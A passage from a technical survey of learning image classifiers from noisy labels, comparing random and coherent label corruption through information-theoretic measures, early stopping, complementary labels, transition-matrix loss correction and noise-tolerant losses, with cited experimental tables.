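| 50% | 22.2 points | 0 |

With 5,000 validation images, chance shifts each accuracy by about 0.7 points, so a lead of 4.5 points is still easy to detect. Under coherent corruption at 50%, the noisy validation set can't distinguish the two learners.

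The comparison is less reliable between classifiers that make different kinds of mistakes. Under random corruption, every mistake lowers the expected noisy accuracy by the same amount. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* gives the relation as

noisy error = η + (1 − ηK/(K−1)) × clean error,

so the classifier with the best noisy accuracy also has the best clean accuracy, given enough validation data. The paper proves that no other kind of label noise guarantees this for every set of classifiers and every dataset. With 42% coherent errors, mistaking an image for an unrelated class costs 0.58 of a correct answer on average, but mistaking it for the class that receives the wrong labels costs only 0.58 − 0.42, or 0.16. A classifier that makes many mistakes of the cheap kind can therefore come out ahead of one that is more accurate on clean labels.

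With 42% pairwise noise, the decision tree depth that scored best on noisy validation labels was 18 percentage points less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. When a neural network was trained on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. The paper does not fully explain the difference. Successive epochs of one network may differ mainly in how much the network has memorised, and a noisy validation set compares models well when that is the main difference between them.

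The experiments covered ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. Training stopped when accuracy on noisy validation labels had not improved for ten epochs, and the best network up to then was tested. In 93% of settings, this method matched or beat stopping based on clean validation labels, within the variation between three runs. On MNIST with random noise, cross-entropy scored 88.4% with early stopping on noisy labels and 34.2% without early stopping.

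Early stopping beat training to the end in 75% of the settings. On CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.3% for networks trained with cross-entropy, but lowered it from 64.8% to 58.0% for those trained with generalised cross-entropy, a loss that resists memorising. Using clean labels to decide when to stop also lowered accuracy with generalised cross-entropy, but only to 62.7%, so the stopping rule probably ended training too soon.

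Noisy stopping also depends on the correct label remaining the most common one. For the asymmetric rule the paper used on MNIST, this stopped being true at a corruption rate of 33%. Noisy and clean stopping gave the same accuracy up to that rate but different accuracies immediately above it, where predicting the wrong label improves the validation score.

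## How much information about the true class each kind of corruption leaves

At a corruption rate of 50%, coherent corruption lowers accuracy far more than random corruption does, even though its labels contain about three times as much information about the true class. This is possible because a network must give each class its correct name to be accurate, but labels can contain information about the true class even when they name it incorrectly.

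Suppose a CIFAR-10 image is labeled "deer". In the cycle Peng and Jin used, half the cats are relabeled "deer", so the image is equally likely to be a deer or a cat and can't belong to any of the other eight classes. Under random corruption at the same rate, it has a 50% chance of being a deer and a 5.6% chance of being each of the other nine classes, so the label doesn't rule out any class.

### Counting the bits

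Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. The mutual information between the clean label and the observed label is how much seeing one reduces the entropy of the other, on average.

When the classes are balanced, all K observed labels are equally common under random corruption and under a full permutation, so their entropy is log K. The mutual information is log K minus the entropy that remains once the true class is known. Part of that remainder is the uncertainty about whether the label is corrupted at all, which is H(η) = −η log η − (1−η) log(1−η). Under coherent corruption there is no other uncertainty. Under random corruption, the wrong label could also be any of K−1 classes, which adds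 log(K−1) in a fraction η of cases. The information left is therefore

random: log K − H(η) − η log(K−1)

coherent: log K − H(η)

The difference, η log(K−1), is zero for two classes and positive for more. For ten classes, the formulas give these values in bits:

| Corruption rate | Random | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 20% | 1.97 | 2.60 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 2.32 |
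| 80% | 0.06 | 2.60 |
| 90% | 0 | 2.85 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 3.32 |

Each kind of corruption leaves the least information about the true class at its plurality limit. Random corruption leaves none at its limit of 90%, while coherent corruption leaves 2.32 bits at its limit of 50%, because the label still narrows ten classes down to two. Random corruption leaves at least that much only at rates below about 13.5%.

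Coherent corruption of 100% of the labels only renames the classes. Every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog", but the labels still sort the images into the same ten groups. A network that would score 95% if trained on clean labels should learn these groups equally well, but score at most about 5% on clean test labels. Shifting each predicted class back by one would restore its accuracy to 95%.

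### Why information does not predict accuracy

Peng and Jin use a related quantity, the relative information loss, to explain why networks can learn from corrupted labels. It is the share of the clean labels' entropy that corruption removes:

(H(η) + η log(K−1)) / log K.

The paper derives its measure of information loss for uniformly distributed errors and does not apply it to its coherent runs. At 50% corruption, uniform errors lose 78% of the label information with ten classes and 65% with a hundred. For coherent errors, the loss is H(η)/log K, or 30% and 15%. The coherent runs still did much worse on both datasets, so a smaller information loss does not imply higher accuracy.

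The formula also doesn't match the accuracy results within random corruption. It gives a smaller loss for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, but the network kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Peng and Jin acknowledge that the effect of the number of classes is confounded with the amount of data, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class.

Their other explanatory quantity, the total amount of correct labelling the network sees, is the same in both series, so it can't explain the gap either. They also write that an incorrectly labelled image provides "zero instructive information for the supervised task", which is too strong for coherent errors. If the learner knows the rule, the label "deer" on a cat narrows the true class to two possibilities.

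An ordinary network is trained without the corruption rule. It learns to predict the labels as given, and its predictions count as errors when those labels name the wrong class. Permuting all the label names, however, would not change the mutual information between the labels and the true classes.

Information per label is also a poor guide to what a network can learn from many labels together. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a fully connected network on MNIST with 80% random corruption, where each label has about 0.06 bits of information about the true class. Test accuracy still peaked at 86%, after about three epochs, because the errors average out over 60,000 images. Labels with 50% coherent corruption each have far more information, but averaging more of them still leaves the true class tied with one wrong class.

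The information in one label doesn't determine whether a learner can recover the true classes, even if it knows the corruption rule. At 50% corruption, a cycle and a mutual swap both leave 2.32 bits of information about the true class in each label, but more labels from the same class help only under the cycle. Under the cycle, a second label raises the average to 2.82 bits, because two different labels identify the class, and further labels bring it close to the full 3.32 bits.

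The learner doesn't know which direction the cycle runs. A group of images labelled half "cat" and half "deer" contains cats if the errors move forward through the list of classes, and deer if they move backward. If the learner knows that the rule is a cycle through that list, one clean label is in principle enough to reveal the direction for the whole dataset.

### When every label is wrong

Random corruption at 100% leaves a little information too, because the observed label is never the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes tested this on MNIST by replacing every training label with a random wrong one. After 200 epochs the network had memorised 96% of these labels, and its test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network can score this far below chance only if it distinguishes the digits well enough to avoid predicting the true class.

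When every training label was wrong, the classifier's test predictions carried about 0.13 bits of information about the true class, close to the 0.15 bits in the labels. When the labels were instead drawn from all ten classes regardless of the image, accuracy was 10.1% and the predictions carried less than 0.01 bits. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, accuracy with every label wrong was 1.6%.

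Test accuracy can therefore fall while the information in the labels rises. When random corruption increased from 80% to 100%, final test accuracy on MNIST fell from 20% to 0.5%, while the information in the labels more than doubled. Baygorrea and Gomes did not test coherent corruption above 40%, so their experiment doesn't include a full renaming.

The result also matters for studies of memorisation, which often use random labels as a task with nothing to learn. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains in an appendix why its random labels can match the true class. If they couldn't, each label would rule out one class for its image, and features that help predict the wrong label could also help predict the right one.

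A complementary label names a class the image does not belong to. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) proposed collecting such labels on purpose. An annotator can answer "is this a cat?" more quickly than they can choose from a long list, and each "no" yields a complementary label.

Their method recovers the ordinary training penalty from labels of this kind. Let L(j) be the ordinary penalty for label j, and C(j) the penalty when j is a complementary label. They choose a loss for which C adds up to a constant M₁ over all K classes and C(j) + L(j) is always another constant, M₂. If the true class is y and the complementary label is equally likely to be any other class, the average complementary penalty is (M₁ − C(y))/(K−1). Substituting C(y) = M₂ − L(y) gives

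L(y) = (K−1) × average complementary penalty − M₁ + M₂.

Minimising the right-hand side therefore trains the classifier to predict the true labels, even though none were collected. The factor K−1 also magnifies chance variation, so the method needs more data when there are more classes. With two classes, a complementary label gives as much information about the true class as an ordinary label. With three classes it gives 0.58 of a possible 1.58 bits, and with ten it gives 0.15 of 3.32. In tests on MNIST with 500 training images per digit, linear classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on three digits and 56–59% on all ten.

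*Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) removed the restriction on the loss and showed how to choose a model's settings without ordinary labels. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) allows any number of complementary labels per example, including none.

*Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) drops the assumption that annotators are equally likely to choose any wrong class as the complementary label. Annotators may prefer some wrong classes, so the method adjusts the loss using the probability of each complementary label given the true class. Complete coherent corruption is the extreme case of this bias. If annotators always label a cat "not a deer", and use a different wrong class for each true class, every complementary label identifies the true class. With ten classes, a complementary label can therefore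 carry between 0.15 bits of information about the true class, when there is no bias, and 3.32 bits, when the corruption is completely coherent.

### What the learned features retain

A network's last layer turns internal features into class scores. If the features still separate the true classes, retraining that layer on a few clean labels should repair most of the damage.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* They trained networks on corrupted labels, then fitted a linear model to the features using clean labels for 10% of the data, or about 50 images per class. The table gives test accuracy in percent for an 18-layer ResNet. The refitted linear model uses features from the network trained with DivideMix. The second column applies the formulas above to 100 classes, for which clean labels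 have 6.64 bits. The random draws could return the true class, but this hardly changes the rates.

| Corruption | Bits left per label | Plain training | DivideMix | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 4.61 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Random 50% | 2.36 | 40.2 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Random 80% | 0.66 | 11.5 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Random 90% | 0.24 | 3.9 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Coherent 20% | 5.92 | 63.6 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
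| Coherent 40% | 5.67 | 45.2 | 55.2 | 74.8 |
| Coherent 80% | 5.92 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 76.1 |

With 80% coherent corruption, refitting DivideMix's last layer raised its test accuracy from 0.2% to 76.1%. That accuracy is nearly the same as at 20% coherent corruption, where the labels contain exactly as much information about the true class. At 80% random corruption, refitting raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Accuracy broadly follows the information in the labels only after refitting.

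The clean labels alone can't explain these scores. In a separate study, *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) trained a different residual network on only 10% of CIFAR-100, with clean labels, and it reached about 33%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that the features of networks trained in the ordinary way usually predicted the true classes better after coherent corruption than after random corruption at the same rate. These predictions improved as the mutual information between clean and corrupted labels rose. A theorem in the paper may explain why. If the wrong label depends on the same features as the true class, a network suited to the original task can learn those features from either label. Under coherent corruption, the wrong label depends only on the true class, so it depends on the same features.

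The pattern was similar when the target was a number instead of a class. A network had to predict the largest number of connections of any node in a graph. Label errors that averaged zero did little harm, but label errors that averaged 10 shifted its predictions. Refitting the last layer on 10% clean data brought the prediction error below 5%.

Under some kinds of corruption, a network doesn't learn features that predict the true class well. In one test, the true label was the position of a coloured pixel added to each CIFAR-10 image, and the wrong labels named the object in the picture. With 75% of labels wrong, a convolutional network learned the objects, and refitting its last layer gave only 15% accuracy. When 80% of the labels were wrong but depended on the true label, refitting gave 97% accuracy.

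Networks that have memorised random errors also keep useful features. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found the main directions in which each labelled class varies within a layer, then assigned each test image to the class whose directions it matched most closely. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 119% of its original value even when the corrupted labels defined the classes, and by up to 229% when all the true labels were used. They did not test coherent corruption. If it affected more than 50% of labels, classes defined by the corrupted labels would mostly contain images of the wrong class, so only the version with true labels should work.

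### How many clean labels it takes

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated T from varying numbers of clean labels, then trained a new network with a corrected loss. The table gives test error in percent, averaged over corruption strengths from 0% to 100%. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and clean share | Coherent, uncorrected | Coherent, corrected | Random, uncorrected | Random, corrected |
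|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 53.3 | 6.6 | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 62.1 | 27.1 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| SVHN, 0.1% | 51.0 | 19.4 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| SVHN, 1% | 51.0 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 28.1 |
| SVHN, 5% | 51.0 | 2.2 | 25.5 | 2.8 |

In every row, coherent corruption gives the higher error before correction and the lower error after it. On SVHN, 0.1% is about 73 images, or seven per digit, assuming the standard training set, and that was enough to remove more than half of the error from coherent corruption. Increasing the share to 1% did not help, so the results with very few labels are probably unstable.

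Random labels are drawn from all classes, including the true one, so at full strength they leave no information about the true class. Including this setting in the averages favours coherent corruption somewhat. It could account for the whole difference after correction on CIFAR-10, but would explain perhaps three to five of the 15 points on CIFAR-100.

With 5% clean labels, CIFAR-100 has only 25 clean labels per class. Giving the method the true T instead of its estimate lowered the error under coherent corruption by less than one point, so 25 labels per class were nearly enough to learn which wrong labels each class received.

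Neither paper tested renaming the outputs, which should take even fewer labels when nearly all the errors are coherent. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network assigns 95% of images to the correct group under the wrong name. With three clean examples per class, or 30 in total, a majority vote within each class would have about a 93% chance of finding the right name for all ten classes. With five per class, the chance would be about 99%.

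## Correcting for the corruption with a transition matrix

Loss correction changes the training loss so that a network trained on corrupted labels learns to predict the clean ones. It requires the transition matrix T, in which each row gives the probabilities that an example of one true class receives each possible label. Patrini and colleagues proposed two versions. Backward correction applies the inverse of T to the losses, while forward correction applies T to the network's predictions before computing the loss.

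Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and coherent corruption at a rate of 40% turns cats into "dog", dogs into "frog" and frogs into "cat". These are T and its inverse, T⁻¹:

| Row | T: cat | T: dog | T: frog | T⁻¹: cat | T⁻¹: dog | T⁻¹: frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.286 | −0.857 | 0.571 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 1.286 | −0.857 |
| Frog | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.857 | 0.571 | 1.286 |

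The network gives one image a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. Its loss depends on which label the image carries:

| Observed label | Ordinary loss | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.777 |
| Dog | 1.609 | 0.299 | 0.916 |
| Frog | 2.303 | 3.574 | 1.966 |

Backward correction replaces each loss with a weighted sum of the losses for all three labels, with a row of T⁻¹ as the weights. For the label "cat", the sum is 1.286 × 0.357 − 0.857 × 1.609 + 0.571 × 2.303 = 0.395. An image of a cat is labeled "cat" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.4, so its average corrected loss is 0.6 × 0.395 + 0.4 × 0.299 = 0.357, the same as its loss under the clean label. The two losses match for any prediction, because averaging over the corrupted labels multiplies the corrected losses by T, which cancels T⁻¹.

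Forward correction uses the transition matrix T to convert the network's class probabilities into label probabilities. Suppose the network predicts 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog. The label "cat" can come from a cat that kept its label or from a mislabeled frog, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.40 for "dog" and 0.14 for "frog". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the image's observed label, and it is lowest on average when the label probabilities match the observed-label distribution. For a clear cat, that distribution is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", which T produces only from a prediction of 100% cat. At test time, the network's class probabilities are used without T.

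The forward guarantee covers only the best prediction, while the backward guarantee covers the average loss of every prediction. However, a backward-corrected loss can be negative. If the network gives an image a 98% probability of being a cat and splits the other 2% evenly, the label "cat" has a loss of −1.29. That loss falls without limit as the predicted probability of "dog" approaches zero. These extreme values average out over many labels for similar images, but a network that memorises individual labels can lower its training loss indefinitely.

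In *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data*, Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020) also used the inverse matrix, but applied it after training, to the output probabilities of ordinary networks. They redrew a share of the MNIST labels from a fixed distribution in which one digit had a probability of one half. The correction raised accuracy from 12.9% to 93.3% when 70% of labels were redrawn, but accuracy stayed near 10% when 90% were. The method needs output probabilities that match the proportions of the corrupted labels, so it suits a network that averages over those labels rather than memorising them. These networks trained for at most 12 epochs, which probably left little time for memorisation.

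### When the matrix has an inverse

Patrini and colleagues' guarantees require T to have an inverse, which it has if none of its eigenvalues is zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a pattern whose shape it otherwise preserves. For a cycle through K classes, the eigenvalues are

1 − η + ηω^k, for k = 0, 1, …, K−1,

where ω = e^(2πi/K) is a complex number whose K-th power is 1. If K is even, then ω^(K/2) = −1, and one eigenvalue is 1−2η. It reaches zero at a corruption rate of exactly one half. If K is odd, no power of ω equals −1, so T has an inverse at every rate.

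With three classes at 50% corruption, an image that is clearly a cat is labeled "cat" or "dog" equally often, so the two labels tie for most common. T⁻¹ still recovers the true class. At this corruption rate, its entries are all 1 or −1, so the probability that an image is a cat equals the observed probability of "cat" plus that of "dog" minus that of "frog". For the clear cat image, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.

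Under random corruption, T has one eigenvalue equal to 1, and the others all equal 1 − ηK/(K−1). T is therefore invertible unless the corruption rate η is (K−1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes.

A small eigenvalue causes trouble even if it isn't zero, because T⁻¹ magnifies chance variation in the label proportions. The table gives the largest possible magnification factor.

| Corruption rate | Cycle, 10 classes | Cycle, 3 classes | Random, 10 classes |
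|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 45% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 49% | 50 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | no inverse | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.2 | no inverse |

In both ten-class columns, the factor is one divided by the size of the margin. Near the plurality limit, correction can therefore need as much extra data as averaging does. Unlike averaging, correction also works beyond the limit. At 80% coherent corruption the factor is back to 1.7, in line with the information that remains in the labels.

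An odd number of classes helps less as the number of classes grows. At 50% corruption the factor is 1/sin(π/(2K)), which is 2 for three classes, 5.8 for nine and 63 for 99.

The missing inverse at 50% is also a limited problem for a ten-class cycle. Raising the probability of every second class and lowering the others by the same amount leaves the observed-label distribution unchanged. For example, an image split evenly among the five odd-numbered classes has the same observed-label distribution as one split evenly among the five even-numbered classes. Real images are rarely that ambiguous. A clear example of class 1 is labeled 1 or 2 equally often, and no other set of class probabilities produces that distribution, because probabilities cannot be negative. Forward correction with the true T could therefore, in principle, recover the classes even at the rate where accuracy collapsed in Peng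 and Jin's experiment. It could not do so for a 50% mutual swap, because the two swapped classes have identical rows in T.

### Accuracy with the true matrix

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections with residual networks on CIFAR and a small fully connected network on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, they changed labels to the next class in a cycle within each superclass. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they corrupted labels from only half of the classes, so a stated noise rate of 60% means that about 30% of all labels are wrong. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The CIFAR figures come from single runs.

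| Dataset and stated rate | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, coherent 60% | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10, coherent 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, coherent 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, coherent 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
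| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 57.9 | 55.1 | 64.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 |

With the true transition matrix T, forward correction removed almost all the damage from 60% coherent corruption on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training on clean labels scored 68.5%. Each cycle has five classes, so T has an inverse at every corruption rate. At 60%, that inverse magnifies errors by a factor of at most 2.8.

Backward correction did much worse, although both methods should reach the same classifier with unlimited data. Patrini and colleagues suggest that either inverting T causes numerical trouble or the loss changes shape in a way that makes training harder. The 20% coherent row is evidence against the first explanation, because T⁻¹ magnifies errors there by a factor of at most 1.5, yet backward correction scored nearly ten points below no correction. A more likely cause is that the loss has no lower limit.

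Forward correction scored higher with 60% coherent errors than with 20% random ones. One reason may be that the network gains less by memorising coherent errors. With 100 classes and 20% random corruption, predicting the true class of a mislabeled image gives a forward loss of 6.2, because that particular wrong label is rare, while predicting the wrong class gives a loss of 0.2. Under 60% coherent corruption, the loss is 0.5 for the true class and 0.9 for the wrong one, so the network gains nothing by memorising the error. For a correctly labeled image, predicting the wrong class now gives a lower loss than predicting the true one, but only by 0.4.

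### Estimating the matrix

Outside artificial benchmarks, researchers seldom know T. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from anchor points, which are inputs certain to belong to one class. For an image that is certainly a cat, the distribution of observed labels is exactly the cat row of T. They first train an ordinary network on the corrupted labels. For each class, they find the image with the highest predicted probability of that label and copy the network's output for it into the corresponding row. They then train again with a corrected loss. To reduce the influence of outliers, they usually use the image at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the highest one.

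If no image belongs to a class with certainty, the estimated row for that class is a mixture of the true rows. In the three-class example, suppose the clearest cat is 90% cat and 10% dog. Its observed-label distribution is 54% "cat", 42% "dog" and 4% "frog", while the true row for cats is 60%, 40% and 0%. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* points out that more data doesn't remove this error. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) measured it under random corruption at 20% and 50%. Removing likely anchor points from the data increased the estimation error, and adjusting T during later training reduced it.

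The network's probabilities can also be wrong. If it has memorised its training labels, it assigns a probability near 1 to the observed label of almost every training image, and the estimate of T is then close to the identity matrix, which represents no corruption. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* found that networks are considerably more overconfident when they estimate the probabilities of corrupted labels than when they estimate those of clean ones.

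Several methods avoid the search for anchor points. The observed-label distribution of any image is a weighted average of the rows of T, so it lies inside the shape whose corners are those rows. Anchor points lie on the corners. Without them, many shapes of different sizes contain all the images' distributions. *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* shows that existing estimators, with or without anchor points, can all be described as finding the smallest shape that contains these distributions. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) proves that its estimate converges to the true T under weaker conditions than the existence of anchor points.

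These results hold for unlimited data. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) provides the first error bounds for a finite dataset. It replaces the single anchor image with a group of images. For each class, the method uses half the data to train a classifier to separate that label from all the others. From the other half, the method selects a group of at least a minimum size in which that label is as common as possible, and counts all the labels in the group. As the group grows, the share of the chosen label fluctuates, levels off near the true value, then drops when images from other classes enter. The best group is the largest one before the drop.

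With probability at least 1−δ, each estimated entry for class j is within

C(R + E) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m)

of the true value. R is the smallest achievable share of images from other classes in the group, E measures how far the selected group falls short of the best one, and m is the group's size. The factor C is 2 divided by the lead of label j's frequency in its own class over its highest frequency in any other class. For a full cycle or random corruption, that lead is the margin. At 45% corruption with ten classes, C is 20 for coherent errors and 4 for random ones. The same impurity in the group can therefore do five times as much harm when the errors are coherent.

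The CIFAR-10 experiments used logistic regression on features from a pretrained image network. The table gives the average absolute error per entry of T.

| Method | Random 20% | Coherent 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Group chosen by score threshold | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| Group chosen by cost-sensitive classifier | 0.006 | 0.015 |

The coherent rule here isn't a permutation, because errors from two classes go to the same label and one label receives none. The comparison also changes both the type and the rate of corruption, so it doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. The error of 0.015 may be larger than it appears, because 80 of the 100 matrix entries are zero under the coherent rule. If all the error fell on the other 20, they would be off by 0.075 on average. At this corruption rate, the clean label is only 0.10 more probable than the corrupted one.

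### Why corrupted labels cannot settle the names

Suppose a group of similar images has the label "cat" 30% of the time and "dog" 70%. They could be cats with 70% coherent corruption, or dogs with 30% corruption in the opposite direction. The same ambiguity extends to the whole dataset. Let the row p hold an image's clean class probabilities, and let P be the permutation that sends each class to its wrong label. Then pT is the observed-label distribution, and at 70% corruption

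pT = p(0.3I + 0.7P) = (pP)(0.7I + 0.3P⁻¹).

The middle expression describes 70% corruption by P. In the last expression, pP contains the same class probabilities under new names, and the matrix describes 30% corruption by the inverse of P. The two expressions are equal for every image, so they imply the same distribution of corrupted labels. No algorithm can choose between them from the corrupted labels, however many there are.

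More generally, reordering the rows of any T and renaming the classes to match leaves the data unchanged. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible orders. Most estimators choose one by assuming that the clean label is the most common label in every class, which is true of at most one order. This assumption holds only below the plurality limit. The alternative is to obtain some clean examples.

This may explain Patrini and colleagues' worst results with an estimated T. At 60% coherent corruption on CIFAR-100, each label is most common among images of the class before its own, so the anchor search should take every row of T from the wrong class. Forward correction with the estimated T scored 15.9%, slightly below training without correction. At this rate the search would fail however many images each class had, although Patrini and colleagues suggest that estimation is hard because CIFAR-100 has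 few images per class.

The MNIST result fits the same explanation. The rule relabels 2 as 7, 3 as 8 and 7 as 1, and swaps 5 with 6. At 60%, the label "7" is more common among 2s than among 7s, and "5" is more common among 6s than among 5s. The search would therefore take the rows for 5, 6 and 7 from the wrong digits. A network trained with those rows would misname these three digits, and it would have no basis for classifying a 2 as a 2 rather than a 7, because the two estimated rows would be identical. These errors should lower accuracy by 30 to 40 points, and using the estimated T instead of the true one lowered it by 32.

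A second ambiguity is how clear the images are. If similar images are labeled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, they could be clear cats with 40% of their labels wrong, or ambiguous images whose labels are all correct. Anchor-point methods assume that clear examples exist, which rules out the second reading for those examples. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) makes a similar argument by mixing some images of one class into the definition of the other and adjusting the noise rates to compensate. Its algebra checks only one of the two observed labels, but the conclusion is right. The paper removes both ambiguities by assuming a specific mathematical relationship between the classes and the image features, along with conditions on the noise that determine which class has which name.

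Collecting several labels for each image also helps. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2023), Liu, Cheng and Zhang study the case where error rates vary by image, so each image has its own T. They prove that identifying T generally requires more than one label per image. *InstanT* (2023) restates their proof that three independent labels are enough and two are not. With two classes, there are three unknowns: the image's probability of belonging to the first class, and an error rate for each class. Two labels provide only two separate facts, how often a label names the first class and how often both do. A third label adds how often all three name the first class.

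The proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about the rows of T. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) defines the Kruskal rank as the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. For K classes, three labels identify T, apart from the names of the classes, if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K+2. A ten-class cycle at 50% corruption has a Kruskal rank of 9, so three such labels give 27, above the required 22. A mutual swap at 50% makes two rows identical, which reduces the Kruskal rank to 1, so the condition fails.

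The labels must also be independent once the true class is fixed. Three annotators who each make their own mistakes can provide such labels. The condition fails if a faulty lookup table converts all three answers in the same way, because every copy then has the same error.

When a researcher has clean examples, correction may not be the best use of them. Patrini and colleagues estimated T for Clothing1M, a dataset of about a million clothing photographs with noisy labels in 14 classes, using 50,000 examples whose labels had been checked. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training the corrected network further on those 50,000 clean examples raised accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network that used the clean examples alone.

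### Training as if the labels were clean

Without T, a researcher can still use noise-ignorant training, which treats the corrupted labels as clean. As Zhu and colleagues proved, no method does much better in the worst case. Their lower bound depends on the relative signal strength, the share of the top class's lead that survives corruption, which is zero if another label takes the lead. Suppose it exceeds κ for all but a fraction ε of images. For any training method, there is then a problem of this kind on which the expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least

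((K−1)/K)ε + c/(κ√n),

where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant.

The first term is the error from guessing at random on the images without signal. Under 60% coherent corruption with clear images, no image has any signal, so the bound for ten classes is 90%. The bound applies to methods without the true T, because they have no way to determine which renaming of the classes is correct. It is therefore consistent with the 68.4% that forward correction reached on CIFAR-100 with the true T.

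Large networks often do badly with noise-ignorant training because they memorise the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training only a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They tested this approach on CIFAR-N, a version of CIFAR with human labels, against four existing methods, including the top three on the benchmark's leaderboard for each set of labels.

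| Labels | Linear classifier on DINOv2 | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator per image (first set) | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.2 | 73.8 |

The linear classifier had the best accuracy in every case except on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 40.2% of which are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even there, the correct class remains the most likely label for all but at most about 4% of images, which is why ignoring the errors can work well.

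The scores are weaker evidence of how the methods handle noise than they appear to be, because DINOv2 had already learned from a large collection of other images. Zhu and colleagues themselves find that accuracy depends on the quality of the features.

Their synthetic tests on CIFAR used random corruption. Under coherent corruption above 50%, a linear classifier on fixed features should learn the wrong name for each class, because it averages the labels it is trained on. But its output probabilities should stay closer to the label proportions than those of a network that memorises its labels, which would make them a better basis for estimating the transition matrix T.

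## Loss functions built to tolerate label noise

Unlike loss correction, a noise-tolerant loss requires neither the transition matrix T nor clean examples from which to estimate it. Under certain conditions, the classifier that minimises the loss on corrupted labels is also the best on clean ones. These conditions are mild for random corruption but strict for coherent corruption.

### Symmetric losses and random corruption

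In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) call a loss symmetric if its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C whatever the network predicts. If L(j) is the loss when the label is j, this means that L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C.

Mean absolute error meets this condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. If the label has predicted probability p, its own difference is 1−p and the other classes' differences also total 1−p, so the loss is 2−2p. Summed over all K possible labels, the loss is 2K−2 for any prediction, which is 18 for ten classes. For cross-entropy, the sum depends on the prediction. With ten classes, it is 23.0 if every class gets the same probability and 41.5 if one class gets 0.91 and the others get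 0.01 each.

The risk of a classifier is its average loss over all the data it could meet. Suppose an image has the clean label y. Under random corruption at rate η its expected loss is

(1−η)L(y) + (η/(K−1)) × (sum of L(j) over the wrong labels).

For a symmetric loss that sum is C − L(y). Substituting it and averaging over images gives

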